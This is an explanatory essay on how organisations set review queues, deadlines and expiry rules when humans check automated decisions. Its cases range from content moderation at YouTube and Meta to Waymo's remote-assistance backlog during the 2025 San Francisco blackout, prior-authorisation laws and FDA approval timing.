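The platform can also control how many cases join the queue. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, software first decides whether to keep a new post up or remove it. It then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue, and later chooses which queued post the moderators see next. The first decision determines whether an admitted post stays up while it waits for review, and a moderator reverses that decision if it was wrong. If the post isn't admitted, the first decision is final.

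The first decision follows the threshold formula. What remains is the loss the platform should expect if nobody reviews the post:

$$\text{loss without review} = \min(r^O, r^R) \times \ell$$

Here $r^O$ is the expected loss per period from leaving a post of that type up, $r^R$ is the expected loss per period from removing it, and $\ell$ is the post's lifetime in periods.

A network might host two types of post, each with a lifetime of 24 hours. Half of its rude jokes do one unit of harm an hour and half do one unit of good, so whether it leaves them up or takes them down, it loses an average of 0.5 units per post each hour, or 12 over the day. Among its clips of war footage, 80% do ten units of good an hour and 20% do ten units of harm. The network should clearly keep the footage up, but it still loses an average of 2 units per clip each hour, or 48 over the day.

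Platforms commonly send posts with mid-range harm scores to moderators, so they would choose the jokes. Lykouris and Weng would prioritize the footage because reviewing it prevents four times as much loss as reviewing the jokes.

Their rule admits a post if this loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. That number is a proxy for how much one more post would delay later ones. With a weight of a quarter, the network would admit a joke only while fewer than three jokes were waiting, and a war clip only while fewer than twelve were. Moderators would see nearly everything on a quiet night but mostly war footage on a busy evening. The software chooses the next post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

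Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with an idealised benchmark that has limited review capacity but reviews every admitted post at once, and they call the extra loss per period *regret*. They prove that regret grows at least in proportion to the longest post lifetime, $\ell_{\max}$, if the software decides everything alone or sends everything to people. Under their rule, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of post types. They also prove that no deterministic policy can make regret grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$.

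If post lifetimes became 100 times longer, the guaranteed maximum regret under their rule would be 10 times as high, while the minimum regret of the software-only policy would be 100 times as high. These results describe how losses grow, but a platform can't use them to calculate how many bad decisions it would avoid this year.

The basic rule requires the platform to know how harmful each type of post tends to be. A second version estimates this from the reviews. This adds some regret, but the added regret shrinks the longer the system runs. A third version groups posts that take about equally long to review, because a platform that sorts posts by their wording has too many types to run a separate queue for each.

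The most important assumption is that moderators are always right. If they misjudge one post in ten, reviewing war footage still leaves a loss of 1 an hour, so a review brings half the benefit assumed in the rule. For posts that the software already judges correctly 95% of the time, their reviews would do more harm than good. Another assumption is that the platform knows each post's lifetime and how quickly people can review each type of post. A platform could measure review speed fairly easily, but a post's lifetime is hard to know before the post has spread.

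Newer work extends the idea to language models that can pass a question to an expert. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns when to hand a question over, but the way the model answers stays fixed. It gets feedback late, and only on the questions it handed over. The penalty for handing one over depends on how busy the experts are, whereas much of the earlier research used a fixed penalty. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also models human review as a queue, and concludes that the decision to involve a person should depend on the reviewers' current load as well as on whether a person would do better.

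One objection to all such rules is that they treat identical cases differently. A post that would get a human review at ten in the morning might get none at eight in the evening. But a fixed rule is unequal too, because the evening post would join the back of a long queue, and a review does little good after everyone has lost interest. Users could still fairly ask to be told which treatment they got.

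### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car sometimes also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits in the road until somebody answers. The filing mentions no time limit or expiry rule.

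The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and Waymo's cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and started parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account, said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

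A rough calculation shows how a well-staffed team can be swamped. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 8,400 an hour, and each car normally asks once an hour. The assistants are then busy only about a third of the time. Now suppose the 829 cars in the blackout each ask after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, requests across the fleet would reach about 12,000 an hour. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then over a third of those 829 cars are standing still at any moment. The request rates and answer times are invented because the real ones aren't public. All seven companies that a US senator questioned refused to say how often remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's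 *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences found in the city's records. People reported 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

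SFMTA admits that it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, and it thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A backlog would produce this pattern, since cars returning to a depot still had to get through the same dark junctions.

Waymo has since made several changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so that managers can react sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026 the company apologised and described a new triage system and more training for hotline staff, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. It would not tell the city's supervisors when it would have more staff capacity, or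 how long its cars had blocked traffic. (The authority's summary refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped repeatedly.)

Marking the area is probably the most valuable of these changes because it removes the cause of the surge. Hundreds of cars were sending help requests about the same power outage, and one person could have resolved much of the problem for all of them.

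Outside experts mostly blamed how Waymo managed its operations. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Carrier Management (2025) that the government should require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

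Smith, a law professor, suspected that the delays came from poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can slow responses more than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request didn't help until the car in front had moved. The best order for the queue then depends on where the cars are, and a system that handles each request separately won't account for this. Smith was speculating about the cause a few days after the event, although Waymo later confirmed a backlog.

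Smith also argued that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help may not qualify as "level 4", which is for vehicles that can reach a safe state by themselves. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. This is a sensible expiry rule, but if it applies only when the connection is lost, it won't help when the connection works but the remote worker is busy.

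### What regulators did afterwards

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The 30-second limit applies to the first responders' hotline, not to requests from the cars.

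Companies must also report every "immobilization". The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, receives confirmation and then drives on would not count. Under this definition, the reports would have left out more than 96% of the stops during the blackout.

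The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses Waymo's passenger service, asked the company in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August the commission's staff approved an expansion of the service in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. The approval contains no finding on what caused the stoppages.

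By then, Waymo cars had contributed to more gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for tougher standards and complained that the manual overrides for emergency workers had reportedly failed. The cause of this gridlock may therefore have been different. On 8 July the head of the federal road safety regulator had warned the industry about a "disturbing trend" of driverless cars obstructing emergency services, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

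A California bill, SB 1246, comes closest to addressing the queueing problem. According to CalMatters, it would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That capacity helps only if there are also enough people to answer. The bill was waiting for a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

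### YouTube and Facebook in spring 2020

Waymo's surge came from extra requests, whereas YouTube ran short of reviewers at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic because they had to stay at home. Normally its software flagged videos and people checked them, clearing millions each quarter that broke no rules. With far fewer reviewers, YouTube saw two options, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It could limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove more videos without a review, which would take down more legitimate ones.

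YouTube chose the second. Between April and June 2020 it removed about 11.4 million videos, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. For violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. To soften the effect on users, it issued strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos removed without review only when it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

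| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, which suggests the additional removals were much less accurate than the usual ones. The total number of mistakes is unknown. Reinstated videos were only 1.4% of all removals, but fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, and those were not a random sample.

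The policy worked as a way to manage a queue. Reviewers faced 325,000 appeals instead of millions of flagged videos, because uploaders did the sorting by deciding whether to appeal. But a legitimate video stayed down unless its owner noticed the removal, knew how to appeal and thought it worth the trouble.

Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, and in some areas it made the opposite error. It relied on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, and with fewer reviewers it removed less. According to its enforcement report of August 2020, the number of such posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second on Facebook, and from 1.3 million to about 275,000 on Instagram. Facebook said it had prioritized the most harmful posts. It also could not always offer appeals, whereas YouTube had assigned more staff to them.

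The contrast between the companies is only partial, because Facebook relied more on software to police hate speech, and the number of hate speech posts it acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in the same period. In effect, its interim rule differed by subject. One argument for this is that software may struggle to tell a post that encourages self-harm from one by somebody asking for help, and removing the second could cut that person off from friends who would respond. But leaving up a post that encourages self-harm can also lead to a death, so the shortage of reviewers made both errors worse, and neither company could easily avoid both.

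### Deciding in advance what a surge changes

YouTube had to choose its policy after losing most of its review capacity, and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged. An organisation can make these choices beforehand by setting a limit on the forecast wait and writing down what will change if the forecast exceeds that limit.

The limit should depend on the costs of the two errors. For the bank's ordinary payments, the threshold for a hold was 0.2% when reviews took a day. It rises to 0.5% if the forecast is two and a half days, and to 1% if it is five. The bank can therefore write a rule that releases the least suspicious payments first as the queue grows, which also shortens the wait for the payments it still holds.

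Such a rule helps most if it starts early. In the surge of 120 cases an hour, the forecast wait reaches 30 minutes after two and a half hours, when 50 cases are waiting. If the team then admits only 90 cases an hour until the surge ends, the backlog will have fallen to 25 by then, and the team will clear it in about an hour and a quarter instead of five hours. But 75 cases get no review, so the rule also has to specify what happens to them.

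Sending fewer cases to review is one response to a long wait. A hospital can also call in another pharmacist, and a robotaxi company can stop accepting passengers. The right response depends on which interim state is tolerable for longer. A social network that leaves posts up during review might start hiding the most dangerous ones when the wait passes two hours, as YouTube did on a much larger scale. If nothing changes, the interim state gradually becomes the outcome, as it did for the posts that stayed up while Meta's cross-check backlog grew and for the people who went without money while California suspended their unemployment claims.

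The limit for returning to the normal rule should be well below the limit for leaving it, such as ten minutes for returning and 30 for leaving. If a team leaves at 30 minutes and returns at 29, it may switch many times in one evening, and nobody will know which rule applied to a particular case.

Somebody must also have the authority to make the change at six o'clock on a Saturday evening. SFMTA wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and rehearse them with city agencies. A rehearsal would test things that queue calculations leave out, such as whether the hotline for reporting a blocked ambulance depends on the same overloaded staff who help the cars.

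## What to do when nobody reviews the case in time

Whether a team turns away 75 cases during a surge or just misses a few deadlines each week, the expiry rule determines what happens to cases nobody has reviewed. Posts in Meta's general review queue, payments on hold and requests from AI agents can all time out this way.

### Five expiry rules

| When time runs out, the system | Whom silence favours | What a reviewer can bring about by doing nothing |
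|---|---|---|
| approves the action | The person who wants it | The action goes ahead and nobody has to sign for it |
| refuses the action | Anyone the action might harm or cost money | The action fails and nobody has to give a reason |
| applies the software's first decision | Whichever side the software took | The software's mistakes become final |
| passes the case to another reviewer | Nobody yet | A colleague gets the work and the blame |
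| extends the wait | Whoever benefits from the interim state | The interim state becomes the outcome |

Only the first two rules are complete. The third becomes one of them once the software has given its answer, and it's a weak choice if the software flagged the case because it was unsure. Passing a case to a second reviewer requires another rule for when that reviewer doesn't respond in time either. If two reviewers each miss 10% of cases independently, only 1% go unreviewed, but in a surge both will be busy at once. An extension also needs a time limit, or a case can wait forever, as a first dose can under South Dakota's rule.

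A designer can use the threshold formula again to choose between approval and refusal, but $A$ and $B$ now measure the harm of a wrong final decision rather than the harm of a delay. A refusal does little harm if the person can easily ask again, as a child can for an app but a buyer can't after losing a house.

The probability that an unreviewed case is harmful also changes if reviewers start with the worst-looking cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged cases are harmful, and by the deadline the reviewers have decided 90% of the harmful cases and half of the legitimate ones. That leaves 20 harmful and 400 legitimate cases, so fewer than 5% of the remaining cases are harmful. If the whole team was off sick and reviewed nothing, the share is still 20%. A system that refuses cases with more than a 10% chance of harm should therefore approve the remaining cases if the team reviewed the worst-looking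 ones first, but refuse them if the team was off sick.

### Silence as consent in money-laundering law

A British bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime may commit an offence by moving it. Under section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the bank can report its suspicion to the authorities and ask for consent to move the money. If it receives no refusal within seven working days, starting with the first working day after the report, it is treated as having consent and can go ahead without committing an offence, according to the official notes to the Act. For example, a bank that reported on Monday 2 November 2026 and heard nothing could move the money once Wednesday 11 November was over.

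A refusal also expires, after a moratorium of 31 days that includes the day the bank receives it. A refusal that arrived on 11 November would block the payment until the end of 11 December, after which the law again treats the bank as having consent. Courts in England and Wales have been able to extend the moratorium since 2017, to as much as 186 days according to Allen & Overy's *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often*.

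Inaction by the authorities therefore favours the customer at both stages. To stop the money for good, they have to refuse in time and then take a further legal step before the moratorium ends. But refusing takes little effort and gains them a month, so an overworked officer might refuse on the seventh day just to keep the case open.

In a 2007 case summarised in New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the agency must keep a refusal under review and consent once it no longer has a good reason to refuse. But in a later case, described in *Money laundering*, the court held that judges should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31-day moratorium. Allen & Overy expected exceptions only in rare cases, such as when a bank had acted in bad faith. A customer whose money is legitimate may therefore have to wait for both periods to end.

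### Tacit approval of permits

The EU's Services Directive, formally *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), applies a similar rule to permits for service businesses. Each authority must set and publish its time limit in advance. If the authority doesn't answer in time, the permit counts as granted under Article 13(4).

The directive limits an authority's ability to stretch a deadline like this. The authority may extend the period only once, for a limited time, and only if the application is complex, and it must give the applicant its reasons before the original period ends. The period starts only when the application is complete, so an official could gain time by asking for one more document, but the authority must tell the applicant as quickly as possible what is missing. Its acknowledgement of the application must also state the time limit, the means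 of redress and, where it applies, that silence will count as approval.

Article 13(4) lets countries make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. This exception is important because an official's silence often harms people who did not cause it. For example, if a city never answers an application to open a nightclub, tacit approval lets the club open, and the neighbours lose sleep because an official forgot the file.

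### Health insurers that miss their deadlines

American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. The insurer controls the delay and pays for the treatments it approves, so treating its failure to answer in time as approval puts the cost on the party that could have avoided it.

From 2026, federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and the children's programme CHIP to answer standard prior authorisation requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours, according to HFMA's *New regulations are projected to bring providers a measure of relief* (2024). NHeLP (2025), a legal advocacy group, reads the rule more narrowly, noting that it sets no universal 72-hour limit for Medicare Advantage and no limits at all for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

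The president of a medical group association wanted missed deadlines to count as approvals, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency responsible, declined. HFMA quotes the agency as saying that a missed deadline generally "constitutes an adverse decision", which the patient can appeal.

Appeals are a poor remedy when an insurer never answers a request. The rule requires insurers to give a specific reason when they deny a request, as the agency explains in *Prior Authorization API*, but a patient who gets no answer has no reason to rebut. Few people appeal even when they are given a reason. In Pennsylvania's individual insurance market, insurers denied 2,135,041 claims and received 3,156 internal appeals, about one for every 680 denials, according to NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025). Patients won 48% of those appeals. These figures cover denials of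 every kind, including some that the insurer later paid without an appeal, so they only suggest what would happen to people whose authorisation requests expired.

The white paper, written for state insurance regulators, also reports an industry survey in which commercial insurers approved 97% of requests for medical services and 90% of those for prescription drugs. If late requests were like the others, automatically refusing them would give the wrong answer for 97 out of 100 medical requests, while automatically approving them would give the wrong answer for three. Late requests are probably harder than average, but they would have to be very different for automatic refusal to make fewer errors.

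Several states have chosen approval:

- Indiana's rule is the broadest. If an insurer misses a deadline or breaks any other requirement of the state's prior authorisation law, the treatment counts as authorised (Indiana Code's *Automatic authorization for failure to comply with deadlines or requirements* (2025)).
- In North Dakota, requests succeed automatically after seven days, or after 72 hours if they are urgent, as Becker's *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (2026) reports.
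- Tennessee allows 72 hours plus, in some cases, one business day. The insurer can stop that clock by asking for more information, but a second time limit then applies, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

New Jersey's law, which Counsel Stack (2023) also publishes, penalises whichever side doesn't respond in time. An insurer that misses the deadline for answering a hospital can't later reject the claim for lack of authorisation, though it may have other grounds for doing so. If the insurer asks the hospital for more information and gets no reply within 72 hours, the request counts as withdrawn. This is fairer than a rule that binds only the insurer, which would let a hospital win approval by ignoring questions. However, the patient can lose out if the hospital doesn't reply.

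Automatic approval only commits the insurer to pay. A doctor still has to prescribe the drug and a pharmacist still has to dispense it, which weakens the usual objection that insurers also use prior authorisation to catch unsafe treatment, such as drugs that interact badly. The objection would be much stronger if the insurer's review were the last check before the patient took the drug.

Marketplace plans could provide better evidence on these laws because they follow state time limits and, NHeLP notes, must publish data on their decisions from 2026. Researchers could compare denials in states where silence means approval with denials in other states. If insurers in the first group of states denied more requests just before the deadline, the laws would be helping patients less than they appear to.

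### How deadlines change decisions

The best evidence on what reviewers do as a deadline approaches comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the agency aims to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For standard drugs it was 12 months, then 10 after a change in 1997.

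A drug isn't automatically approved when the FDA misses its review deadline, and no law forces the agency to meet that deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes. But missing too many deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, so its staff had a strong reason to finish just before a deadline and much less reason to hurry after missing it.

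Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that it hadn't yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and by month eight that likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in month six. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

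There is more dispute about whether the rush also made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, finding that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug was withdrawn or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

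Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had left out many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can noticeably change the result. Only 28% of the drugs counted as near the deadline, so Throckmorton was probably using a wider definition.

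Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 with 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They controlled for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. They suspected that the problems arose in the last stage of a review, when staff settle the label and the plans for managing risks.

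A competing explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided when the deadline approaches. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides some support for both explanations. Among 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, as one would expect if the easy cases finish early. Difficulty is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the 2012 comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably no easier to review.

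In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues found no link between when in the review period a drug was approved and whether it later received a new boxed warning or was withdrawn. They used the agency's own database of 219 drugs, all submitted after the 1997 change. But only 30 of the drugs received a new warning and 11 were withdrawn, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues also counted safety communications, which made up almost half of their 123 events. So the effect on timing is well established, while the effect on safety is likely but could be small.

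Reviewers also rush to meet deadlines that nobody has set. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that American regulators gave 15% of their approvals in December, and regulators in Europe and Asia 21%, when an even spread would be about 8%. Approvals also rose just before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but neither group showed a rise before the other's holiday. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects. Companies don't seem to have caused this by timing their riskier applications, because drugs due for a decision in December were no worse than others. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, but the American result held after adjustment for this.

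A rushed regulator could reject drugs as easily as approve them. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators lean towards approval because approvals look productive and the harm takes years to appear, whereas a rejected company complains at once. The same reasoning applies to a moderator or fraud investigator with five minutes left to decide, but they may lean the other way. If managers blame the investigator for every scam that gets through and never hear from honest customers, a rushed investigator will refuse.

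### Setting a deadline and an expiry rule

Suppose an online marketplace holds 1,000 listings a month for children's car seats because its software suspects that the manufacturer has recalled them. The marketplace first needs to know how long reviews take:

| Days since the flag | Listings decided | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 |
| 2 | 970 | 30 |
| 3 | 980 | 20 |
| 4 | 982 | 18 |

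The marketplace then works out what to do with a listing that nobody reviews. Staff check a sample of these listings and find that 10% are for recalled seats. If selling a recalled seat causes an average of £500 in harm, approving an unreviewed listing has an expected cost of £50. If a wrongly refused seller loses £40, refusing the listing has an expected cost of £36. The marketplace should therefore refuse unreviewed listings, and reviewing them correctly would save an average of £36 each.

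The deadline depends on whether one more day of waiting is worth its cost. Let $h$ be the chance that someone reviews the case during that day, $L$ the expected loss if nobody ever does, and $c$ the expected cost of the extra day. Extending is worthwhile when

$$hL > c$$

If a day's delay costs an honest seller £5, then $c$ is £4.50, because one leftover in ten is a recalled seat whose delay costs nothing. Reviewers decide 70 of the 100 listings left after the first day, so the second day is worth £25 per listing. The third is worth £12. The fourth is worth only £3.60, because reviewers reach just two of the remaining 20, so the deadline should be three days. (If reviews picked up again later, perhaps because a specialist works only on Mondays, the marketplace would have to compare longer extensions as well.)

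The figures in the table may change once the deadline is in place. FDA staff shifted their decisions from month 12 to month 10 when their time limit changed, and the marketplace's reviewers may similarly leave more listings until the third day. The marketplace should measure again after a month or two and check whether late decisions are worse than early ones.

The three days should start when each listing is flagged, so that listings don't all expire at five o'clock on Friday. To handle surges in drug approvals, Cohen and colleagues suggest capping the number in any month and putting approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second look. Here, a cap on decisions would push more listings into expiry, so a second look is more practical. The marketplace could have another reviewer check a random tenth of the decisions made in the last hour before expiry.

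Warnings have to go out early enough for a proper review, because a warning five minutes before the deadline would mostly produce guesses. After two days, about one listing a day, or 30 a month, is still waiting. If a review takes ten minutes, a second reviewer can easily handle them. The marketplace should warn the seller too, because a photograph of the serial number might settle the question. It should also tell the seller at the start when the hold will end and what will happen if nobody answers, much as European authorities must do for permits.

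Finally, the marketplace should keep a record of every listing that nobody reviewed in time. It should include the time of the flag, the reviewer assigned, whether that reviewer opened the case, the warnings sent and the outcome. The outcome should be labeled "expired", not "refused". Otherwise managers will think a person judged the seat unsafe, and engineers may train the next version of the software on expired cases as if reviewers had decided them.

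Staff should check the expired listings afterwards, which is easy with only 20 a month. If they find only three recalled seats among 120 listings over six months, the expected cost would be £12.50 for approving an expired listing and £39 for refusing one, so the marketplace should then start approving them.

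## Posts and videos waiting for a moderator

If a video of that morning's protest is held for three days, it will lose most of its audience, because posts get most of their views while they are new, as Meta told the Oversight Board. A car seat listed for sale can still sell after the same delay.

### What a platform can do with a flagged post

Showing the post and removing it are only two of the options.

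| Interim state | Cost to the poster | Cost to the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | None | Full exposure if the flag is right |
| Reduce distribution | Lost reach, often without knowing it | Followers may find the post, but few others will |
| Cover with a warning | Some viewers turn away | An extra click |
| Hide with a notice | All views during the wait, and perhaps some suspicion | No access, but people know a review is under way |
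| Remove | All views, and perhaps a penalty on the account | No access, and often no sign that the post existed |
| Withhold earnings | Late income | None |

Leaving a post up lets it proceed. Hiding it with a notice is a hold, because the post comes back with its link and comments if a moderator clears it. Removal is also a hold if the platform restores the post automatically, but a halt if the poster has to appeal or upload it again. The other three options are restricted states, and they protect different people.

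A warning screen or an age limit protects viewers but does little for the person shown. Meta left up an AI-generated, sexualised video that impersonated a woman but showed it only to adults, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). The age limit did nothing for the woman. The Oversight Board took up the case in February 2026 and overturned Meta's decision in June. Meta had meant the age limit as its final decision, but an age limit used during a review would also fail to help the person shown.

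Reduced distribution is the hardest state for a poster to detect. If a video stops appearing in recommendations, the person who made it may think nobody liked it and never complain. The harm can still be large. Meta's software removed a video showing the scene after a strike at or near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, and Meta restored it only after the Oversight Board (2024) picked the case. When it did, Meta added a warning screen and excluded the video from recommendations. The Board accepted the screen but concluded that the exclusion failed to respect freedom of expression.

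### How cross-check left posts up

Meta's cross-check programme left flagged posts up while people reviewed them again. It began in 2013, and by October 2021 its lists held about 660,000 users and other entities such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add entries.

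The Oversight Board's 2022 opinion described how the programme worked at the time. When software or a moderator flagged a listed user's post as breaking the rules, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team agreed with the flag, the post went to the Early Response Team, whose members knew the policies better but relied on translations. They could remove the post, consult policy, legal and communications staff, or refer the case to Meta's leadership. Counting the original flag, a post could go through five reviews before it came down.

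The process ended as soon as any reviewer found the post acceptable, so the system was much better at avoiding wrongful removals than at catching harmful posts. Suppose each reviewer misjudges one post in ten, independently of the others. A legitimate post that faces two reviews after the flag has a 1% chance of removal, since both reviewers would have to be wrong. A harmful post has a 19% chance of staying up for good, since one wrong reviewer is enough. With four reviews, the figures are 0.01% and 34%. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err toward leaving posts up because of "the perception of censorship".

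The reviews were also slow. Meta aimed for the regional team to answer within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. These averages are hard to reconcile. Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the queue, and at 12 days each they would bring the overall average to about five days even if every other post were decided immediately. Either the figures cover different periods or the true average was well above five days.

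Meta said that posts it ranked as less severe waited longest, with spam behind hate speech, for example. But when the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, it stayed online for more than a day. An internal review found that people viewed the video 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also told the Oversight Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but in this case had only removed the content.

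During the year before the opinion, the overturn rate for listed users ranged from 30% to 90%, and Meta left flagged posts up pending review at both extremes. When the rate was 90%, nine in ten flagged posts were legitimate, so leaving them up protected a good deal of speech. At 30%, seven in ten of the posts left up broke the rules. If wrongly showing a post is as bad as wrongly hiding it, posts should be hidden when the chance that they break the rules is above 50%, so leaving them up was right when the overturn rate was 90% and wrong when it was 30%.

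These rates also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Meta gave the Board no data on whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones, and the later reviews could involve staff who managed Meta's public relations. A high overturn rate could therefore mean that the first flags were inaccurate or that reviewers were lenient with important users.

### The general queue and its expiry rule

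In 2021 Meta began adding a second queue, open to any user's post. Software ranked flagged posts by how sensitive the topic and the poster were, how severe the penalty was, how many people were likely to see the post and how likely the flag was to be wrong. The highest-ranked posts entered the queue and stayed up for two to four days. If nobody reviewed a post in that time, Meta carried out its first decision, usually a removal or a warning screen.

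| | Listed users | General queue |
|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | Users and pages on Meta's lists | Anyone, if the software ranked the post highly |
| State during the wait | Up | Up |
| Time limit | None | Two to four days |
| Expiry rule | None; every post waited for a reviewer | Apply the original decision |
| Overturn rate | 30% to 90% | About 80% in February 2022, about 70% from March to May |

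If the unreviewed posts resembled the reviewed ones, at least seven in ten of Meta's actions at expiry were mistakes. The true share was probably lower, because the ranking put likely false positives near the top and reviewers saw those posts first. Even at half that rate, more than a third of the actions would have been mistakes. The Oversight Board noted that the regional teams had to finish the listed users' posts before turning to the general queue, so when there were too few reviewers, celebrities' posts stayed up while Meta took down ordinary users' posts.

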